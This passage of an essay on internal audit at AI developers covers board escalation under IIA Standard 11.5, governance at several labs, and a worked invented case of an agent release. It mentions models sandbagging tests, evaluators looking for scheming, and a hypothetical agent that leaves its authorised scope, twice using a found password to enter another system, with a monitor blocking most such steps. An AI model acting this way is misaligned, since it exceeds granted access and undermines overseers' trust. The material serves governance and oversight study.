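Some of the IIA's wording supports considering the public, but it sets no separate limit on risk to outsiders. The IIA describes the public interest as covering a society's social and economic interests and overall well-being, and its statement of purpose for the profession includes an organisation's ability to serve that interest. Neither passage contains a "must". The list of harms in the guidance on Standard 11.5 covers stakeholders, and so the public, but it sets no such limit either. At most, this wording helps the chief audit executive interpret an unclear risk appetite. If the board has never said how much danger to outsiders it will tolerate, she has good reason not to assume that it will tolerate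 a great deal.

Her stronger argument comes from the company's own objectives, since the IIA defines risk in terms of them. OpenAI opens both of its frameworks with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under the IIA's definition, a public disaster is therefore a risk to OpenAI's objective even if the company would survive it financially. Both frameworks also count deaths and damage outside the company, so they already contain a limit on harm to outsiders, though a vague one. An auditor at a developer whose only stated aim was return on investment would have a much weaker argument.

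Either way, the company still chooses how much danger to impose. The law could take that choice away, but so far it often relies on documents that the developers write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed that developers share common capability limits. InfoCom reports that the company thinks society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Until a law or a shared standard sets a figure, a chief audit executive can hold a developer only to the limits it has accepted.

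### Objections to the auditor's judgement

The chief audit executive compares management's decision with the board's limit and leaves the directors to settle the matter. This answers much of the objection an executive may raise, that auditors shouldn't second-guess commercial decisions because people who don't have to win customers can always recommend more caution. The objection has force when the limit is vague. If the framework only requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, then a conclusion that it has failed to do so is partly the audit executive's own opinion about the product. The remedy is to agree on more precise criteria with the board before a particular launch is at stake, because any measure proposed afterwards will look like an attempt to stop the launch or to save it.

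Auditors may also lack expertise, and few could judge whether a model's help would really shorten a terrorist's work. But much of an audit concerns the process around the tests, which doesn't require that expertise, and the chief audit executive can hire specialists for some of the rest. If the specialists disagree and the framework gives no way to choose between them, she may be unable to conclude that the risk exceeds the limit. She can still report that the company lacks an adequate criterion for a decision it is about to make, which is an ordinary audit finding that directors can understand.

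A chief audit executive who raises too many false alarms may lose the board's attention. Suppose managers accept 40 notable risks in a year and two of them exceed the board's limits. If she escalates 12, including those two, ten are false alarms, and by autumn the directors may be skimming her papers. Standard 11.5 prevents some false alarms by having her speak first to the responsible manager and then to senior management, since either may show her that she is mistaken. The IIA's guide also recommends that she define the ratings of findings in advance, so that auditors rate similar problems alike and "high" keeps its meaning.

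If the auditor escalates only when she is certain, she will raise fewer false alarms but may miss one of the two risks that mattered. Fear of looking foolish is a poor reason for silence, and the IIA (2024) lists a new requirement that auditors show professional courage by communicating truthfully and acting appropriately, even in difficult situations. How many false alarms the board should accept to catch one real risk depends on the harm. A missed breach costs the shop some money, and better screening can stop further losses. A developer may be unable to take back a model once people have copied it, so its board should be willing to accept more false alarms.

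### Relying on safety staff and outside evaluators

A chief audit executive at an AI developer will have to use other people's test results. She can rely on them as evidence of what a model did under test, but she still has to decide whether the risk exceeds the limit. If she hires outsiders to do part of the audit work, she is still ultimately responsible for supervising it under Standard 12.3.

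Before relying on a test result, the auditor should find out whether the testers were competent and tested the right thing, and whether anyone with an interest in the launch could change their report. Under OpenAI's own framework, tests should use the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker would try to get as close to that as possible. Even an independent evaluator can show little about the released model after two days with an early version that refused half the questions.

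Reassuring test results need more scrutiny than alarming ones, because a failed attempt to get dangerous help from a model is weaker evidence than a successful one. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also considers whether a model might be sandbagging, which means performing worse in a test than it would in real use, and recommends either a test method that overcomes this or a deliberately high estimate of the model's abilities.

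Safety staff work for the executives who want to launch, so a warning from them usually goes against the pressure they are under. An auditor can take such a warning seriously without repeating the tests. She should examine their reassurances more closely, starting with the limitations noted in the Safeguards Report. She should also read the evidence behind a warning, because some safety staff may exaggerate to win a bigger budget.

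Outside evaluators are freer to disagree, but a developer may not have any. OpenAI commits to using third parties only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". A release may therefore comply with its framework without outside testing. If the chief audit executive reports on such a release, she should tell the directors that she is relying entirely on the company's own staff.

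## Who could carry out the duty at an AI developer

The duty in Standard 11.5 needs a chief audit executive to perform it and a board to hear the report. Every large AI developer has a board or belongs to a company that has one. It is much less clear whether any has internal auditors who look at model safety. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers hire outsiders to test particular models and certify their information security, but finds little evidence that anyone checks a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework.

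### OpenAI

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or his designate has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety Advisory Group advises on the decision. It can recommend anything from approving the release to requiring more tests or stronger safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A recorded rejection would be one of the clearest signs of an accepted risk that an auditor could find, because an executive would have declined a proposal to reduce the risk. It wouldn't show by itself that the risk exceeds the company's limit.

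The advisory group can't perform the auditor's duty, because its advice feeds into the decision and so puts it on the second line.

The Safety and Security Committee is a better place to take a complaint. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. It therefore has more freedom to act than an auditor, who can invoke Standard 11.5 only if management has gone past a limit.

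Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, and had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its job. Kolter described these as requests, so it is unclear whether the committee would have ordered a delay if the company had refused.

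Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, but many of his fellow directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, doubted that people on both boards could ignore the potential profits. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who attends the business's board as a non-voting observer.

The committee also depends on the information it receives. In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. On an ordinary reading of "may", some determinations go to neither. An internal auditor could tell the committee which determinations it hadn't seen.

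She could also settle simpler matters of fact for the board, such as who is testing the models, which directors shouldn't have to work out from newspapers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic

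Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the final say to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how they determine whether the company's risk assessments, and the development or release plans that follow from them, are adequate. Because the officer helps make these decisions, the officer can't independently tell the board that one of them took too much risk.

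The executives' approval isn't enough in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little risk to what other companies' systems already cause. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains these approvals before proceeding. Internal audit would be a sensible choice, because someone has to judge whether an argument "relies heavily" on comparison with rivals, and the executives have an interest in concluding that it doesn't.

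Anthropic's stock market prospectus describes decisions on development and release as case by case. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on a dangerous release. The board can still overrule Amodei, because a chief executive's authority comes from the board. But without a rule that sends such a decision to the directors, they may not learn of it until after the launch.

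Anthropic's trust is meant to consist of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to the company's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it chooses. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

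At Anthropic, a chief audit executive's "board" would be the directors, not the trust, so Standard 11.5 would not require her to inform the trustees, although the company could write that into her charter. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board, so a private meeting without senior management would have to exclude the chair. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither works for Anthropic, so it would be better for the audit executive to report first to that committee and the audit committee.

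### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies and doesn't name one person who makes the final decision. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Neither framework gives a board committee the power to halt a particular model.

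Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have internal audit functions that report to a board committee, but neither has said publicly whether its auditors examine model releases. Their directors also answer to founders who hold most of the votes. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is both its chief executive and its chairman.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, so the relevant directors are those of a listed company whose business extends far beyond AI. Who at xAI takes a release decision, and whether any auditor looks at it, is not publicly documented.

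### Stock exchange rules and state law

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and gives newly listed ones a year to set it up. A company may hire an outside firm for the work, but not the firm that audits its accounts. Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected. Alphabet and Meta trade on Nasdaq, and Anthropic's shares began trading there on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's listing, the largest by an AI company to date, therefore did not require it to have an internal auditor. OpenAI is a private company, so neither exchange's rules apply to it.

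Nasdaq requires an audit committee of independent directors. Anthropic is exempt from some Nasdaq rules because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee, according to The Standard. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, so a chief audit executive at Anthropic would have independent directors to report to.

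The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also encourages listed companies to have internal auditors. It requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and many companies use internal auditors for this. Those auditors may spend all their time on revenue and payroll, so a developer could have a head of internal audit and still have no one auditing model safety.

The main state laws don't require an internal audit function either. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

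The California act requires the company to let staff who work on safety risks report a serious danger anonymously inside the company, and to share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an allegation concerns an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. These reports could bring an accepted risk to the board without an auditor, but only if an employee speaks up, and the board might not hear about it for three months.

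A firm that performs an outside audit, whether required by a state or voluntary, typically checks compliance with a framework over a past period and then leaves. It has no duty under Standard 11.5 unless the company has hired it to provide internal audit services. A law that requires outside audits could therefore improve the evidence about a developer while leaving nobody responsible for telling the board when management accepts too much risk in an upcoming release.

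### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The European Union comes closest to asking for an internal auditor. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of the code covers the management of systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories agree to define responsibilities for managing this risk "across all levels of the organisation", give the people responsible appropriate resources, and promote "a healthy risk culture".

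The measure that spells out the commitment requires signatories to assign someone to give the board, or another suitable independent body, assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. It gives a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit and a sub-committee as examples. The code also lists internal audit, "if available", among the parties to whom a company allocates responsibility. A signatory could therefore comply without a chief audit executive if it had an equivalent arrangement.

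Gomez and colleagues likewise conclude that the code formalises the expectation of assurance at board level but lets the company decide who provides it and how. The code also has no close equivalent of Standard 11.5, so a head of assurance could report once a year that the processes are broadly adequate and never mention the release on which the chief executive rejected his advisers' recommendation. If the company appoints a chief audit executive who follows the IIA's Standards, that person has a duty to escalate.

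OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta declined to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can choose another way to show that it complies.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) was among the first papers to argue that developers should set one up. He notes that outside corporate governance, people often call any check by a company's own staff an internal audit. A developer can therefore truthfully say it audits its models internally without having an internal audit function.

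He first explains why the risks are hard to manage. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, companies struggle to prevent harm from a model after release, and models can spread quickly. The risks are also hard to assess, and developers didn't seem to follow established practice in governing them. He argues that internal audit could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate view of the current risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The whistleblower role matters most for Standard 11.5, because an engineer who knows that executives overrode a warning can tell the auditors without going to the press.

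Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. Those studies come from other industries, and the association may exist because well-run firms are more likely to invest in audit. They make it plausible that internal audit would help an AI developer, but they don't measure whether it would catch an unsafe release.

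He also names three limits. One is that internal audit slows work, because engineers and safety staff have to answer questions and produce documents when they are busiest. The delay might be worth it if a mistake can't be undone, but a company that fears losing its lead will notice the delay before the benefit.

Senior management can also gain control of internal audit, even if it formally reports to the board. The chief audit executive at an AI developer may own shares that gain value after a successful launch, which would give her a personal reason not to tell the board about excessive risk. The board can reduce this danger by paying her in a way that doesn't depend on releases.

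The third limit is that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. An auditor who doesn't understand how users get round safeguards may confirm that the safety team completed every test on its list without noticing that the list was poor. Directors could then be worse off than with no audit, because the audit would falsely reassure them.

### Four design choices

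Gomez and colleagues ask how a developer that has already decided to set up internal audit should do so. They examine what the auditors cover, who does the work, how often, and what information the auditors see.

Audits can cover three levels. At the model level, auditors ask whether the tests and safeguards for the model work. At the system level, they ask whether the company can detect and contain misuse, and at the governance level, whether the right people take decisions with the right information. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as users find new attacks. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. Equifax, the American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017, had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known security holes open.

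An auditor looking for accepted risks mainly needs to examine the governance level, because that is where executives reject advice, grant exceptions and let deadlines slip. At the model level she would learn that a safeguard is weak, but not that the chief executive knew this and launched anyway. She also needs some evidence from the other levels to check that the papers the executives saw were accurate.

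A company can employ its own auditors, outsource internal audit entirely, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists. Employees know the company and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may suspect them of protecting their employer. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the company consultancy. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced internal audit in 2018, then combined outside and in-house auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive with outside specialists. This arrangement also suits Standard 11.5, because the person with the duty to tell the board works at the company every day and may hear about a disagreement before anyone writes it down.

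Audit frequency is harder to get right at an AI developer than at a bank. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, or more than three releases between annual audits. The table applies their four options to a risk that executives accept at release.

| Option | When the auditor would learn of the risk |
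|---|---|
| Annual audit | Up to a year after the decision |
| Quarterly audit | Up to three months after, at a high cost in staff time |
| Unscheduled review | Six to eight weeks after someone asks for it |
| Continuous automated checks | Almost at once, but only if a system records the decision |

Even the unscheduled review, which the paper presents as a fast response, would take between 38% and 51% of the average time between releases, and it would start only if someone noticed a reason for it. Automated checks are quick but limited. A company could program its release system to alert the auditors if a model is about to be released without a Safeguards Report, but no program will detect an exception that the chief executive agreed to in a private conversation.

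The final choice is access to information, which the paper divides into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide. Procedural information, such as test methods and system documentation, shows how the controls are supposed to work. Operational information, such as interviews, incident records and internal messages, can show that staff ignore the procedure. Technical information, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), system logs and raw test results, is the most dangerous to leak.

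Developers might refuse auditors the last kind on security grounds, but there are ways to share it safely. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to the written reasoning of two of its models so that Apollo could look for scheming. METR, another evaluator, used only documentation to review how OpenAI tested an open-weight model. If a developer still refuses, the auditor should state that she can give only limited assurance.

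### Learning of the risk in time

Suppose a developer's safety staff find on Monday that one attempt in 50 gets past a safeguard, and recommend a delay. On Wednesday the executives decide to launch the model anyway, and it goes out on Thursday. The auditor must know by Wednesday to have any chance of warning the board before the launch.

Of the four design choices, scope and access to operational information matter most. The head of internal audit needs the papers that the decision-makers receive, at the same time as they do, and a notice whenever an executive rejects a safety recommendation or grants an exception. She doesn't need the model weights. The company can arrange both the papers and the notices for any release, regardless of how often it audits the area in full. Whether the auditors are employees or an outside firm matters less, because a contract can require the company to send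 an outside firm the same notices, although outsiders are less likely to hear about a decision that nobody wrote down.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. Executives who know that every rejected recommendation goes to the auditors may press the safety staff to soften recommendations first, so that there is nothing to reject. The head of internal audit would therefore need to interview the staff who ran the tests, and they would need to know that they can approach her. The launch team may also start to treat her presence as approval, in which case she will later have to judge a release that she appeared to endorse. She should therefore receive the papers and ask questions, but have no vote and sign nothing that authorises the launch.

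## Escalating a model release, step by step

In this invented case, an AI developer plans to release an agent on Tuesday 9 March. The agent is a model that carries out tasks on customers' computer systems by itself. The board allows an agent to leave its authorised scope, meaning the files and systems that the customer has opened to it, in at most 0.1% of tasks. On Thursday 4 March, the internal auditors read the test results. The agent left its scope in 9 of 2,000 test tasks, or 0.45%.

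Management wants to release the agent because a second program, called a monitor, watches it and blocks forbidden steps before they take effect. In trials the monitor stopped 36 of 40 such steps. Paul Strand, who runs the agent product, is the risk owner. Martin Keogh, the chief operating officer, decides whether to release the agent. The board next meets on 25 March.

### The numbers

The company expects a million tasks a day, so the board's limit works out to 1,000 stray runs a day, meaning tasks in which the agent leaves its scope. Without the monitor there would be about 4,500. If the monitor stops 90% of them, about 450 get through, less than half the board's limit.

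The agent would clearly fail without the monitor. If its true rate of stray runs were 0.1%, only about one in 4,000 tests of 2,000 tasks would produce nine or more. The release therefore depends on the monitor, and the evidence that the monitor works comes from 40 trials.

Forty trials give only a rough estimate of how often the monitor stops stray runs. A monitor that stops 76.3% of them would stop at least 36 out of 40 in about 2.5% of such tests. Applying that 2.5% cut-off at each end gives the commonly used 95% interval, which here runs from about 76% to 97%. At the low end, the monitor would miss 23.7% of the 4,500 runs, or roughly 1,070 a day.

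| Assumption | Stray runs a day | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 4,500 | Exceeded |
| Monitor stops 90%, the best estimate | 450 | Met |
| Monitor stops 76.3%, the weak end of its interval | About 1,070 | Exceeded |

The verdict turns on whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the cautious one, and the board's wording doesn't settle that.

Accountants face the same problem when they test a sample of payments. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, treats the error rate in a sample as the best estimate of the true rate, but requires auditors to consider the risk that the true rate is higher. Under the board's *AS 2315*, an auditor who can tolerate errors in 5% of payments may rely on a control if a sample of 60 contains none. If the sample contains two, its error rate is only 3.3%, but the auditor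 may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is too high. This is a good argument for the cautious estimate, but the rule covers company accounts, so it isn't evidence of what this developer's directors meant.

The chief audit executive finds better evidence in the paper the directors approved when they set the limit in November. Under that paper, the company must "show" that an agent meets the limit before release. A best estimate from 40 trials doesn't show that, so she reads the limit as applying to the cautious estimate.

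The result is close enough to depend on how cautious she chooses to be. If she accepted a one in 20 chance of being misled by a lucky set of trials, instead of one in 40, the weak end of the interval would be 78.6%, the figure would be about 960 a day, and the release would pass. She uses the 95% interval because the company uses it in all its test reports. If she picked a stricter measure for this release alone, Keogh could fairly accuse her of choosing it to get the answer she wanted.

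The agent's rate of stray runs is also uncertain. Nine stray runs in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.85%. At 0.85%, with the monitor at the low end of its estimated performance, about 2,000 stray runs a day would get past it. She leaves that figure out of her main argument because it assumes that both sets of tests understated the risk by chance.

### Thursday 4 March: confirm the finding

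She has about a day to check the figures. Under the IIA's Standard 14.1, information is more reliable if auditors obtain it directly or corroborate it, and it is sufficient if another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. So her staff get the logs of the nine stray runs and the 40 trials from the test system instead of copying the figures from the launch presentation.

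The auditors check that the team tested the version it is about to release, and that the monitor blocks a step before the agent takes it. If the monitor only raises an alarm afterwards, the agent has already left its scope, and the figure to compare with the limit is 4,500.

They also ask where the 40 trials came from, because the agent strayed only nine times in the tests and at least 31 trials must have another source. The engineers who built the monitor wrote all 40. People who know what a monitor looks for may write attempts it is good at catching, even without meaning to. The true rate could then be below 90% for a reason that no statistical interval takes into account.

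If auditors can't test an item in a sample, the PCAOB ordinarily has them count it as a failure. If the logs were missing for two of the monitor's 36 successes, the result would fall to 34 out of 40, and the cautious figure would rise from about 1,070 to about 1,340 a day.

Under the same rule, auditors should consider the nature and cause of failures as well as their number. In seven of the nine runs the agent opened a neighbouring folder, and in the other two it found a password and used it to enter another system. All nine count equally toward the board's limit, but the directors would probably want to know about the two that involved a password.

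The auditors should question the test engineers in person, because people explain things in conversation that they would leave out of an email. They should request the logs in writing, to have a record of when they asked. They don't need a lawyer yet, unless the logs show that the agent entered a system belonging to someone outside the company.

One bad sign at this stage is that auditors receive a summary instead of the logs. Another is that a count drops from nine to six without a new test because somebody decided three of the runs "don't really count". The IIA treats failure to provide information on time as interference. It treats pressure to change a finding as a possible impairment of the auditors' independence, which the chief audit executive must report to the board. If managers restrict access and she can't settle it with them, Standard 13.3 requires her to report that to the board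 as well.

The auditor can also delay the escalation herself, and if she is still polishing the report on Monday, she has defeated its purpose. The calculation has to be right by Thursday night, but the full audit report can wait.

### Friday 5 March: speak to the risk owner

On Friday morning she meets Strand, with the calculation on one page. Under the IIA's guidance, the meeting is for sharing her concern, understanding his view and agreeing on an updated plan. He may also know something she doesn't. For example, if he has a newer monitor that has been tested in 200 trials, the matter could end there.

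A face-to-face meeting is better than a memo because Strand can correct a mistake without having to defend a written position. She should send him a short summary the same day and ask him to correct it by Saturday noon. She doesn't need to involve a lawyer or a director yet, but she can find out, without saying why, whether the chair of the board's safety committee will be reachable on Monday.

She proposes 60 more trials of the monitor, written by people who didn't build it. If it again stops 90%, the total will be 90 out of 100, the lower end of the interval will be about 82%, and the cautious figure will fall to about 790 a day. They should agree on the pass mark before the trials start. The release passes if the monitor misses at most nine of the new 60, because 13 misses in 100 put the cautious figure at about 950, while 14 put it just above 1,000. The trials would take two working days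 and delay the release.

Strand suggests releasing the agent to a tenth of the customers instead. This would cut the cautious estimate to 107 stray runs a day and do less harm if the monitor turned out to be weak. But the board set its limit as a share of tasks, and that share would still be 0.107% (107 in 100,000). The directors might gladly accept the smaller release, but Strand doesn't have the authority to accept it for them.

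Strand then declines the extra trials. He says a large customer expects the agent on Tuesday and the best estimate is well inside the limit. She doesn't have to persuade him. Under Standard 13.1, auditors must try to reach a mutual understanding with the managers concerned, but they don't have to change their results without a valid reason. Both sides must be able to express their positions, and it makes sense to let Strand write his own so that he can't later say she misrepresented him.

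An open refusal is easier to deal with than vague agreement. If Strand says he'll "look into the monitor" without giving a date, she has nothing to check. If he says only Keogh can move the release, Strand isn't the person accepting the risk, and she should see Keogh at once. A request to wait for the final figures, due on Tuesday afternoon, amounts to a refusal.

### Saturday 6 March: speak to senior management

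The IIA's *Implementation Guide Standard 2600*, which accompanied the old rule, let the chief audit executive choose whether to speak to one senior executive in private or raise the risk in a meeting with specialists from several departments. In private, Keogh can change his mind without losing face in front of the launch team, though he can also misremember the conversation. In a larger meeting, somebody may spot an error in her figures, but she may be alone against eight people who have worked towards Tuesday for months.

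She could start with a private call on Saturday morning and follow it with a short meeting that afternoon with Keogh, Strand and the head of safety testing. The head of safety testing should be there because Keogh is likely to ask how good the trials were, and she would otherwise have to answer for work that isn't hers.

The guide also raises the question of whether to consult the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, for instance when the company may have broken a law. If the 0.1% limit appears in the company's published safety framework, she should call the general counsel on Saturday, because releasing the agent could make a public statement untrue. The call is less necessary if the limit appears only in the board's minutes. Lawyers may advise her to write less or to send everything through them. She can take their advice on the wording, but the general counsel shouldn't decide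 whether the board hears about the risk.

She should tell Keogh that she will go to the board on Monday if they don't resolve the matter, and show him the figures she would use. In the IIA's March 2026 article *Elevating Internal Audit Communication With the Board*, Fábio Pimpão, who directs internal audit at Whirlpool, says top executives need to be prepared for what the board will hear. He adds that an auditor who takes a serious concern to the audit committee without first working out a clear plan with others puts everyone in a bad position.

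That is good advice for most audit findings, but this release is on Tuesday. If she needs an agreed plan before she can speak to the directors, Keogh could stop her by not agreeing to one. She owes him a warning and a fair account of his view. In the same article, Sarah Francis, a partner at the accounting firm EY, says clear escalation routes are critical when management may not have properly resolved a risk.

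Keogh listens but keeps the release date. Like Strand, he reads the limit as applying to the best estimate. He also argues that the company will learn more from a week of real use than from 60 staged trials. This is his strongest argument, because real customers will lead the agent into situations that no tester thought of. But it is an argument for changing the limit, since the board asked for evidence before release and his plan would collect it afterwards.

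She should worry if the meeting moves to Wednesday, or if Keogh asks her to lower the finding's rating while leaving the facts as they are. She should also worry if she is asked to keep the discussion out of writing. She can agree not to circulate minutes, but she still has to make her own note.

### Sunday 7 March: judge whether the matter is resolved

On Saturday evening she gives Keogh until six o'clock on Sunday to send any new proposal. The Standards don't require a deadline, but without one his last offer could arrive an hour before the launch. The table shows how she might judge different answers.

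| Answer from management | Does it resolve the matter? |
|---|---|
| The release moves back a week for 60 more trials | Yes, until the results come in |
| The release goes to a tenth of the customers | No, because the rate stays the same |
| The team will improve the monitor within 30 days of release | No, because the agent may exceed the limit for 30 days |
| Minutes show that the directors meant the best estimate | Yes, because that figure is 450 a day |
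| A new test puts the monitor at 97% | Only if her staff can see the logs |

The minutes are worth rereading on Sunday because they could prove her wrong. If the November paper didn't contain the word "show" and nothing else indicated which estimate the directors had in mind, she couldn't honestly conclude that the risk exceeds the limit, and Standard 11.5 requires that conclusion. She could still go to the board under Standard 8.1, which requires her to give the directors information she judges valuable for their oversight. An unanswered question about their own limit, two days before a release that depends on it, surely qualifies. Her memo would ask them what they meant, without claiming that anyone had exceeded the limit.

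In the case as it stands, Keogh writes on Sunday afternoon that he is comfortable with the release and considers the discussion closed. She concludes that senior management hasn't resolved the matter.

She is most likely to deceive herself at this step, because after three days of argument a vague offer can look like a solution. She can check by writing down what the offer will change by Tuesday morning. If the team will only hold a meeting, nothing has changed. It also helps to have a senior member of her staff who wasn't in the room with Keogh read the offer.

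### Monday 8 March: go to the board

The board's next meeting is 17 days away, so she has to reach the directors sooner. The IIA's *Implementation Guide 2060*, also written for the old Standards, advised chief audit executives to arrange an earlier discussion if an accepted risk, such as a major fraud, was too urgent to wait for a scheduled meeting. It also suggested agreeing in advance on how to report urgent matters.

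Such an agreement can be short. The University of New England in Australia has a two-page protocol, *Communicating the Acceptance of Risks* (2019), approved by the chair of its audit and risk committee. Auditors must bring any risk they believe is unacceptable to the chief audit executive, who reports it to senior management and, if necessary, to the committee. The protocol sets no time limits and provides no way to reach the committee between meetings. That may be enough for a university, where few decisions become irreversible over a weekend. An AI developer's protocol should also name the director to phone, a substitute if that director is unavailable, and the number of hours management has to respond.

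At eight on Monday morning she phones the chair of the safety committee, and an hour later she sends the memo. She does both because a call leaves no record and a director may not open an email until evening. She also tells Keogh and sends him the memo. The IIA advises chief audit executives to tell senior management about their private discussions with the board unless that would be inappropriate, for example because the discussion concerns an executive's misconduct. She thinks Keogh's decision exceeds his authority, but he made it openly.

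She should ask the chair for a two-part committee call that day. Keogh attends the first part, so that the directors can hear his side of the technical dispute and question them both about the figures. He then leaves, and the directors can ask her what she wouldn't readily say in front of him, such as whether the safety staff agree with her or whether anyone pressed her to change the finding.

In *Whose Risk Is It Anyway*, published by Corporate Compliance Insights, an internal auditor describes taking a refused corrective action through the same steps. The escalation worked, but the auditor notes that other audit committees are sometimes less supportive.

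If the chair replies that the matter can wait until 25 March, she should repeat that the release is tomorrow and ask for a decision, since the chair may not have understood the timing. She should also be wary if Keogh offers to brief the directors for her. He is welcome to give his view, but she has the duty to inform the board.

### The record

Since Friday she has been keeping the record that the guidance on Standard 11.5 suggests. By Monday morning it looks like this:

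| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | After release, the agent may leave its authorised scope in more than 0.1% of tasks. Limit: 1,000 a day. Best estimate: 450. Cautious estimate: 1,070. |
| Reason for concern | The monitor's 90% comes from 40 trials, all written by the engineers who built it. In two test runs the agent used a password it had found. |
| Management's reason for not acting | Mr Keogh applies the limit to the best estimate. He expects to learn more from real use, and a customer is waiting. |
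| Person who accepted the risk | Martin Keogh, chief operating officer |
| Dates of discussion | Paul Strand, 5 March. Martin Keogh, 6 March, and by email on 7 March. |
| Actions taken | Internal audit proposed 60 more trials on 5 March. Mr Strand declined that day and Mr Keogh on 6 March. |

The decision-maker's name is the entry in the record most likely to cause trouble. Strand proposed the release and Keogh decided on it, so the record names Keogh. She should tell him on Saturday, while he can still object that someone else made the decision. An executive who learns that the record will name him may also reconsider the decision.

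If she spoke to someone alone, the IIA suggests a memo to file, which is a dated note that she keeps on record and doesn't send to anyone. It is best to write it within the hour, because a note from Saturday is more credible than one reconstructed in April after something has gone wrong.

### The memo to the board

The directors need less than the record contains. A memo that they can read in two minutes on a phone might run as follows:

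> To: Chair of the safety committee
> From: Chief audit executive
> Date: Monday 8 March, 9:00
> Subject: Agent release tomorrow at 10:00 exceeds the board's limit
>
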